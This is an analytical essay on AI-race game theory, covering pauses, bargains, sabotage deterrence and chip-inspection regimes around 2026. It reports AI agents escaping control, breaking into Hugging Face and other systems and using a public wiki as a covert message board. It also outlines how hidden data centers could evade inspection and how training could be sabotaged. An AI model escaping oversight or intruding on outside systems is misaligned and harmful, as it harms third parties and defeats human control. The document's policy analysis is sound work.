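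Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing labs would use half their compute for capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, not whether they do. It also shows how much slower progress would be under a common rule, on the same assumptions.

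If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent, and the prize would explain 44 percent of the difference on average instead of 65 percent. The method stops working if the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the disregard for others' losses would already push labs past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates were 5 to 10 percent, though the survey question was not limited to a critical period at full speed. The method also fails if the critical period would last less than about 13 months at full speed.

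The common rule is based on the labs' interests. It leaves out the value of AI to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, and it assumes that no foreign developer is catching up. If the rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent. American labs that wanted to keep a five-month lead over China could not delay that long.

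The labs in Gan's model start level, so his results do not directly describe a race with a clear leader, but his formula for the prize suggests how a lead would matter. A lab that was a year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. Gaining another month would be worth about 16 percent less to that lab than in a level race, and about 6 percent less to each rival. On those numbers, even a year's lead would leave all three labs with most of their incentive to hurry.

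## When a leader gains by stopping

A leader can use part of its lead to be careful. In his early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could use six months of that time to make its AI systems safe and still be ahead. He said two evenly matched countries would have no good options, because each would have to worry that the other's systems were unsafe and that the other would use them to dominate it.

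The American lead in 2026 was closer to five months than two years, and people disagree about how much time safety work needs. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or hack in any serious way. He compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

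Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, matches safety plans to the time available. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, the US government one to three years, and a leading company acting alone two to nine months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Five months is too short on either Amodei's or Lifland's estimate.

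### How long a pause can last

A leader that is five months ahead can usually stop for longer than five months, because a follower that copies has less and less to copy as it catches up. In the gap equation, if the gap G has settled and the leader then stops completely, a follower whose own research speed is c draws level after

G × ln(1/c) / (1 − c)

months. The values of c in the table are invented. The table starts from a five-month gap and also shows what happens if the leader stops for only three months and then returns to full speed.

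| Follower's own research speed (c) | Months until it catches a stopped leader | Lead left after a three-month stop | Months to regain half the lost lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.1 months | 35 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 2.4 months | 7 |
| 0.2 | 10.1 | 2.6 months | 4 |

The same gap can therefore allow a pause of five months or ten, depending on how much of the follower's progress comes from its own research. A three-month pause shrinks the lead by about half in every case. The leader regains most of that loss within a year if the follower depends on copying, but the loss is nearly permanent if the follower has strong research of its own.

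The leader could also try to cut off copying during the pause. If it succeeded completely, a five-month gap would last 5/c months, which is 10 months at c = 0.5 and 25 months at c = 0.2. At c = 0.9 it would last only 5.6 months, hardly longer than with copying.

A leader loses less of its lead by slowing down than by stopping. As long as it moves faster than c, its lead shrinks and then holds steady. With c = 0.5, a leader at three-quarters speed would keep a lead worth 2.5 months of normal progress. If it moved more slowly than c, the follower would eventually pass it.

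*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same situation but lets the follower's own research speed up as its compute grows and its models improve. Gan assumes, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan then sets the strength of copying to fit that assumption, so the model's estimate that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying is not a measurement. For the same gap and copying share, the simpler formula gives 12.4 months.

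If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, less than the six-month lead. A follower whose research is accelerating can make the same progress in less time than the leader took. This is impossible in the gap equation, where c is constant. AI is now speeding up research, so a leader with a five-month lead cannot safely assume that it can pause for five months without being caught.

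A leader might keep an advantage even after its rival catches up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that having about nine times as much AI compute as China matters more for the US than its few months' lead in research. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That puts c in the gap equation at a little over 0.5, the middle row of the table. The American lab could use up its lead on safety work and then match the Chinese lab's pace with only part of its chips. The argument fails if export controls fail, and it weakens if Chinese companies pool their compute while American companies do not.

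### When to use the time

A month of caution may be worth more later, when the models are more dangerous and can help with safety research. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* sets out a plan for an imaginary responsible developer. At first the developer builds more capable models as aggressively as it can, while preparing strong security and ways to use AI for safety research. It considers a long coordinated pause only after AI has made software research more than about three times as fast. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's software progress had sped up two- to threefold by the autumn of 2026, so under this plan the decision about whether to pause is near.

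Waiting to stop is also risky. In Gan's calculations, the leader faces three quarters of its risk in the last three months of the 18-month critical period. Some safety rules slow the leader mainly at that late stage. They make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but make a catastrophe more likely overall, because the follower can catch up while both have very capable systems. A leader that keeps its whole lead for the end may therefore use it up when a close rival is most dangerous. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to gain time for negotiating with China.

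### Two firms and a moving safety limit

A leader that has enough of a lead to stop may still prefer not to. Fudenberg and Koh examine this choice in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total progress it has made. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and their progress determines how much capability is safe.

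A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm exceeds this limit. The hazard rises with how far that firm is above the limit, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The follower's capability adds no risk. Development costs nothing, so risk is the only reason to slow down.

A firm's profit is proportional to

exp(aA − bB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number a measures how strongly its own progress raises its profit, and b measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a is larger than b, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

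When both firms are at the safety limit, a firm that slows from full speed to g gives up (1 − g)a of profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm avoids the (1 − g)b of damage that the rival's extra progress would have done. Slowing together therefore costs each firm only (1 − g)(a − b).

Each firm weighs this cost against the danger of racing. Because that danger grows during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which an endless race starting at the safety limit would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard. There are three possible outcomes.

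| Effective hazard | Outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only | Both firms earn more by racing, even counting the risk |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | Each firm prefers to do what the other does |
| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing only | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival races |

This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma that AI companies say they are caught in. Whenever the two firms would earn more by pacing together, they can keep doing so, because each sees the other's speed and can respond immediately. But the firms consider only their own profits, so when the effective hazard is below the lower limit, they race willingly, and the public bears a risk it might not have accepted.

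Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms have less to give up. Higher risk also helps, as does patience, since the worst danger in a race comes later. But if the hazard rises linearly above the safety limit, both racing and pacing are always possible at some levels of danger, however close g is to 1.

### A pause that pays only if the rival joins

In one example, a is 2, b is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed. The lower limit is then 0.5 and the upper limit is 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between these limits, so both racing and pacing are possible. The leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the safety limit, and the follower's is 0.10.

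Suppose the leader slows to the speed of safety while the follower catches up at full speed. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race as well and earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial rate of profit, 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. If the follower slows to that speed too once it has caught up, the leader earns 0.3699, calculated from the same formulas, which is 7 percent more than it would have earned by racing from the start.

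On those numbers, the leader should slow down if it sees more than a 17 percent chance that the follower will too. In an equilibrium where both firms race, the leader is certain that the follower won't. A credible sign that the follower would slow down could change the leader's mind, even if the leader still thought the follower would probably race.

The result depends on how far ahead the leader is. In this model, a follower always races until it is level, so a leader that slows down loses its whole lead before the safe period begins. With a lead above about 0.29, the leader would lose more during that wait than it would gain from the later safety, so it would keep racing. Amodei's example suggests the opposite, since he thinks a long lead gives the leader time to be cautious. He assumes that the leader will still be ahead after taking that time.

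AI followers are probably somewhere between the two. They do not slow down out of caution while they are behind, but those that rely on copying the leader slow down when it does. The leader can therefore keep some of its lead during a short pause. This cannot happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model because neither firm copies the other.

A leader may also keep racing because it is already far above the safety limit. If it pauses, its existing systems stay dangerous until safety research catches up. If that takes a long time, the leader gives up years of growth while still running the risk. Close to the limit, the wait is short and stopping is worthwhile, which is an argument for stopping early.

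### Hidden progress and slow detection

Firms can respond immediately only if they can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until release. If the delay before release is L, a firm that secretly goes back to full speed can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it will not recover the lost ground.

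With the same values for a, b and g, and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety limit, their formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to about 0.61, long enough to build a secret lead of 0.3. With a longer delay, the firms face a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by breaking away but both would earn more if neither did. When the effective hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm would not want to race even in secret.

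AI companies have such delays, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten these delays by reporting on models before release.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies two firms that can never restart once they stop. In the model, developing the technology is dangerous but existing systems are harmless, so disaster becomes impossible once both firms stop. A firm deciding whether to continue compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with the hazard rate.

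If each firm can observe the other perfectly, both stop by a definite point. A firm still running alone at that point would want to stop, so the other can stop first without fear that its rival will carry on. Competition can still push them well past where a firm without a rival would stop. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a market and the hazard grows exponentially with capability. A firm whose rival had never started would stop at a capability of about 1.9, while two close rivals might continue to about 3.5, where the hazard would be nearly twice as high.

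When a firm stops, its rival keeps gaining on it and the danger keeps growing until the rival notices. If detection is slow enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes. If detection is faster, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. While they wait, they develop the technology past the point where they would otherwise have stopped.

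Trust matters as well as speed. Suppose each firm would stop now if the other did, but suspects its rival may be the type that never stops. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first remove the prospect of an immediate stop. Each firm may decide to wait for proof that the other has stopped, since that proof would come soon. Both firms stop immediately only when detection becomes even faster. A modest improvement in monitoring might therefore not help.

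### When a government would choose a moratorium

Governments worry about power as well as profit. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A catastrophe harms each state by an amount C, measured relative to the value of a safe win.

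In Roussel and colleagues' model, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner was racing and none if it was pausing. They base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban.

The leader's chance of winning, if both states make the same choice, is

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

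where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the leader has an 88 percent chance. If it pauses while the follower races, its chance falls to 62 percent, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 percent.

The table shows how large C must be before each state prefers to pause. The figures come from the formulas in the paper's appendix, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

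| Choice | States level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | 0 |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Suppose two states each think a catastrophe would be C times as bad as winning is good. If they are level and C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If one is ahead, it will pause even if the follower doesn't once C is above 1.4, because it will probably win anyway and most of the danger comes from its own haste. The follower has more reason to race, since taking risks is its best chance of winning. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower does not. Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other.

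So a leader may need less persuading to stop than a follower. That fits what happened in 2026, when several leading American executives asked for a slowdown, although they could have had other motives, and the model is about states rather than companies.

Reducing the winner's advantage makes both sides readier to pause. If W is 0.7 and the gap is still 0.2, the leader pauses alone when C is above 0.6, and the follower joins it when C is above 2.2. If W is below about 0.22, the follower would join a paused leader even if a catastrophe did no harm beyond the loss of the prize. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence might therefore persuade a follower to stop more easily than a warning about the danger would. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide the race. With W back at 1, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the leader's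 threshold to 0.7 and the follower's to 1.6.

If governments believed that uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, C would presumably be well above 3.6. Its value depends on how likely they think such a catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be. Roussel and colleagues see signs that official concern is rising, such as the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023 and the agreement the following year to form a network of AI safety institutes. These are weak evidence of willingness to stop, because a government gives up very little by signing a declaration or opening an institute.

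Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the arguments about danger were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause, and that people who wanted a pause should first look for better evidence. He got some of that evidence when OpenAI's agents escaped in the summer of 2026. That September, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

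### Whether everyone would share the damage

Fudenberg and Koh, like Roussel and colleagues, assume that a catastrophe would hurt both sides, which gives a leader a reason to stop and a follower a reason to stop too. But the accidents of 2026 mainly hurt outsiders. According to Parrack, over the summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, used a German software wiki as a message board, and got into a government parks app in Australia, among other things. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misconduct by its agents.

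A company that ignores harm to outsiders will underestimate the danger of racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, suppose half of the effective hazard of 0.9 fell on the public, leaving 0.45 for the firms. That is below the lower limit of 0.5, so the firms would race even though the total danger had not changed. Legal liability could bring the hazard firms face closer to the total by making them pay for the harm they cause.

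Some of the damage fell on OpenAI alone. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed it by weeks to months. If haste regularly causes such delays, a company has reason to slow down whatever its rivals do. Parrack thinks a steadier pace might not slow the United States at all. That seems optimistic, because OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic at the frontier again by November despite its setbacks.

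A follower's system can also cause harm. Fudenberg and Koh tie the hazard only to the more capable firm. Roussel and colleagues end their game when one state wins, though they acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. If a careful leader stops and a careless follower catches up, the pause has only postponed the danger, unless the leader has used the time to find safety methods that the follower will adopt.

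### More rivals and unknown risks

The AI race has more than two participants, and Fudenberg and Koh note that one of their results for firms with perfect information holds for any number of firms. The last firm still running would want to stop. The second-to-last knows this, so it can stop too, and so on back to the first. But this works only if every firm can see the others and trusts all of them to reason the same way. If a leader has three rivals and each is independently 80 percent likely to stop if it does, the chance that all three will stop is about half.

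Roussel and colleagues expect that a moratorium would be harder to sustain with more states. If each country's laws bound all its companies, there would be only one decision per country.

The models also assume that everyone knows the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that put the effective hazard at 0.4 would race whatever its rival did, while one that put it at 1.1 would want to slow down even if its rival did not. AI experts disagree by much more than that. Two companies could both act reasonably and still fail to agree on a pause because their estimates differ. The leader usually learns of new dangers first, since it has the most capable systems, but its rivals may suspect that its warnings are meant to slow them down.

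In November 2026 Amodei argued that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers build and test their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. But a company that stopped capability research could move some researchers and chips to safety, which would shorten the wait and make stopping more attractive than it is in the model.

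## Getting a rival to stop: bargains, threats and inspection

A leader that slows down will eventually want its followers to slow down too. Paying them to do so is difficult because neither side can be sure the other will keep its promise, and no court could hold the American and Chinese governments to such a deal. If the payments are spread over time, a follower that stops its research falls further behind as long as the leader continues, and the leader has less and less reason to go on paying. By the time the leader breaks its promise, the follower may be too far behind to do anything about it. If the leader pays everything in advance, the follower can take the money and resume its research.

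*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows how a deal in which the leader pays the follower not to race can fail before any money changes hands. Suppose the follower would give up once it was ten steps behind. The leader could then stop paying, so the follower would go back to racing at nine steps, while it still had a chance. Expecting this, the leader would stop paying at eight, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier step. Payments can work if discoveries are rare, because the follower can then expect many years of money before the gap grows too wide. They tend to fail when discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is far off.

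### Paying in technology

Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader share technology instead of money. In their model, each new discovery has a small chance of producing transformative AI. That ends the race, and from then on it rewards the winner and harms the loser. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader ever fails to share, the follower can resume the race from as good a position as it had at the start, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets technology without paying for the research. Both also face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

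Whether the leader and follower agree to a deal depends on the gap between them. A follower close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead sees little need to offer concessions to a rival that will probably lose anyway. In one example, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one. If the follower is one discovery behind, it refuses the deal. If it is two behind, both accept, and if it is three or more behind, the leader refuses. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

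The effect appears only when ordinary advances in AI are moderately valuable and the stakes of the final prize are high. If ordinary advances are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal, as in the patent races. If they are worth a great deal, the temptation to break a deal is too strong at any gap. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing by three quarters in the same example, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

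The bargain can sometimes survive without inspectors. A follower able to do research in secret might still choose not to if transformative AI is a long way off, or if an accident would probably expose the research. If the leader could hide its discoveries, the two could agree that it would hand over discoveries at fixed intervals. But a run of bad luck might leave the leader with nothing to hand over, and the follower could not tell this from cheating.

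Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Scholars disagree about how much the promise contributed to this outcome, and some studies have found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

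The treaty also left the American and Soviet arsenals free to grow. It is therefore a better precedent for the United States and China persuading other countries to stay out of a race than for one of them persuading the other to drop out.

Chinese developers would have little reason to give up research in exchange for American technology, because they already get a good deal of it through distillation and other leakage. The United States would have to stop the leakage first or offer something it can withhold, such as advanced chips. But chips already delivered would help China if it later broke the deal. The Chinese government would also have to accept that the United States would reach transformative AI first.

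### Threatening sabotage

A state that can't win the race can try to stop anyone else from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's AI chief, argue that this threat already exists. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

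The argument for deterrence is that a state close to building superintelligence endangers its rivals, whether it loses control of the system or keeps control and uses it against them. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeds, and because each state expects this, none makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of attacks that begins with spying. Next, insiders or hackers secretly tamper with training data or make chips fail more often to spoil the new model. Training is unpredictable enough that the victim might not suspect anything. The attacks then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state could bury its data center, but construction would take three to five times as long, cost up to several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep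 out hackers or disloyal employees.

The threat falls mainly on whoever is ahead. It could therefore make a leader slow down even if its followers had promised nothing.

One weakness is that a state has to know when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that this kind of standoff is stable only if each side can both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND doubts that outsiders could follow progress toward AGI precisely. A government could misjudge a rival's progress, as the CIA did in 1949, or attack a project that was no threat.

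Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would be easy, because a spy would need only an undiscovered flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But the same security holes let followers copy the leader, so the leader has good reason to close them, and its rivals would then see less.

It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Mueller lists several defenses, including hiding facilities and spreading the work over spare sites. OpenAI had accidental setbacks in 2026 but was roughly level with Anthropic again by November, so a saboteur would probably have to attack repeatedly. Mueller points out that attacks that take few resources are hard to deter even when they are unlikely to succeed, so the result might be constant minor sabotage that stops nobody.

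He also suggests that China might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them. In that case, sabotaging those companies would cut off one of China's sources of progress.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers on both sides believe in it, and that there is always someone who doesn't. Such a person might take a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a wider attack. The standoff would also be temporary, because better chips and algorithms keep shrinking the project a saboteur has to find. The paper concedes that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

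Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on what each level of attack means, building data centers far from cities, and using inspections to identify those that only serve customers. Miles Brundage, in the RAND collection, distinguishes threats that enforce agreed safety standards from strikes that happen partly because no standards exist. Threats seem safer as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades and hope it will push states toward verification.

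### What a lead could win

A state has much less reason to sabotage or race a rival if the winner could not dominate the loser. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the RAND-edited collection, argues that even a large lead in AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

The leader could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or building a nearly perfect defense. To destroy them, it would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and bomber at the same moment. The strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test together, and the rival could add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since a desperate country could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities or send them by underwater drone. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy,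 yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident, because they think AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defense work. Fearon answers that the threatened country would adapt, for instance by moving its missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy ships could not hunt them. New weapons also need factories and trained crews, so a five-month lead would probably be too short to build and deploy them before the rival caught up, though a lead that kept growing might be enough.

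Fearon does allow for smaller gains, such as better targeting that could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems that act on their own, and nuclear weapons would not protect anyone against that.

If Fearon is right, both governments overestimate what they would gain by finishing first. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner makes both sides more willing to pause. But in Stafford and Trager's model, a smaller advantage can make the leader less willing to share technology. Mueller adds that governments act on what they believe, so the fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if no such strike was possible.

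### The AI Futures Project's plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a deal between the American and Chinese governments that would not require either to trust the other. Its announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, describes a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

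The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains it in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them into data centers that the other side could inspect. Companies could keep training better models, up to a limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

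The group expects China to agree partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would give up its lead in exchange for knowing that China was not racing ahead in secret.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Cotra's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute implies a similar delay. A project with 1.5 percent of the usual chips and equally good researchers would work at about 12 percent of the usual speed, so it would take 12 years to get through the 18-month critical period in Gan's model.

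Alexander also warns against going too slowly, because agreements may not last. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but by his account the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore thinks both sides should aim to finish the work within a decade or two.

In the discussion under the group's announcement, one critic objected that someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centers useless. Defenders replied that the plan does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that most of it depends on large amounts of compute. The critic wanted to ban researchers from sharing their results, but a defender answered that this would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous the technology was.

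In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the deal could work without trust. Each government would have to trust the original chip declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and believe that the other was not using inspections to spy. The Soviet Union had similar worries about opening its territory under the Baruch Plan. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

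### What inspectors can find

Checking a data center is fairly easy once inspectors know where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system in which resident inspectors watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. If the inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have the chips switched off.

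New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Inspectors at TSMC and the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory could record each chip and follow it to its data center.

Finding chips that a country has already hidden is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is roughly 5 percent of the total, three times the share that the AI Futures Project assumes, though governments would have access to better records.

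Large data centers can be recognized in satellite images by their cooling equipment, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* also uses to estimate their capacity. Satellite images can also expose false claims. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements about sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates did not always match the visible construction.

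Smaller data centers look ordinary. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to complete a forbidden training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations, while two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. The times are based on each H100 chip performing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed.

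| Hidden H100 chips | Chance of discovery | Time for 10²⁴ calculations | Time for 10²⁷ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Low, since the site looks like an ordinary building | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | High, unless the owner conceals the site | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | High, though concealment may be possible | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

Satellites could therefore help enforce the higher limit but not the lower one. The stricter treaty would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, and a group near that size is far too small to see from space.

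A determined government could hide more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts and points out that some aircraft carriers have reactors that size, so a secret site might not need the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a country could run as many chips under the sea, though only under demanding conditions, and that underwater microphones and drones might find them. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and their construction would be easier to hide because a government could pass off the digging as mining, but they might be easier to find once built.

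Inspectors may learn more from people than from satellites. They can interview researchers, protect informants, and ask why well-known scientists have stopped publishing or changed jobs. Evaluators who work inside a company can learn about models it has not released, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. Few other methods could uncover a new algorithm or a small experiment, which may leave no trace outside the building. Brundage thinks outside signals alone will probably not show whether a known data center is doing civilian or military work.

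### How much a cheater could gain

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a hidden site must be for inspectors to find it, but not how long the search would take. The search time matters because, as Fudenberg and Koh found, slow detection makes cheating more attractive. It probably depends heavily on whether someone who knows about the site reveals it.

The next table applies Cotra's square-root rule to a state that cheats while its rival has stopped completely. It shows how much progress the cheater would make before being discovered, in months of normal frontier progress. The first column compares the cheater's secret chips with those of a program running at full speed. The table assumes that the cheater's researchers are as good as that program's.

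| Secret chips | Research speed | Gain if discovered after six months | Gain if discovered after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.12 | 0.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 5% | 0.22 | 1.3 months | 5.4 months |
| 25% | 0.5 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 100% | 1 | 6 months | 24 months |

If the cheater started five months behind and had 5 percent of the usual chips, it would need about 22 months to catch up with a leader that had paused. A small secret project is therefore a slow way to overtake such a leader, and a leader several months ahead could still be in front even if it discovered the project late. The calculation leaves out copying, which would speed the cheater up, and the difficulty of keeping a large research staff secret.

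A state could gain much more by breaking the rules in its declared data centers, where it has enough chips to work at nearly full speed. Six months of undetected cheating there would gain it more than the American lead of 2026. But inspectors can watch those sites most closely, so stationing inspectors there is probably more urgent than improving satellites.

This advantage for inspectors will shrink as AI becomes cheaper to train. If the cost of a given capability keeps falling fourfold each year, as Amodei estimated, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take 10,000 in about 20 months and 1,000 in 40. By then, in the spring of 2030, a site able to train it could be mistaken for a supermarket. An agreement would last longer if it also slowed research on algorithms, but inspectors find that research hardest to detect.

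## The 2026 attempts to slow the frontier

Inspectors can check a slowdown only after somebody agrees to one. In 2026 the most prominent calls for a slowdown came from executives and employees of the leading companies, so the year is a test of whether the leading developers can slow a race. They produced letters, essays and a White House accord, but the clearest delays lasted only weeks.

### A model held back

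On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, under a program called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The partners included Google, a direct competitor, as well as Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, according to the AI vendor WaveSpeed.

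The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks later. The delay cost Anthropic some sales, but its staff had the model throughout, so they could continue research on the next one.

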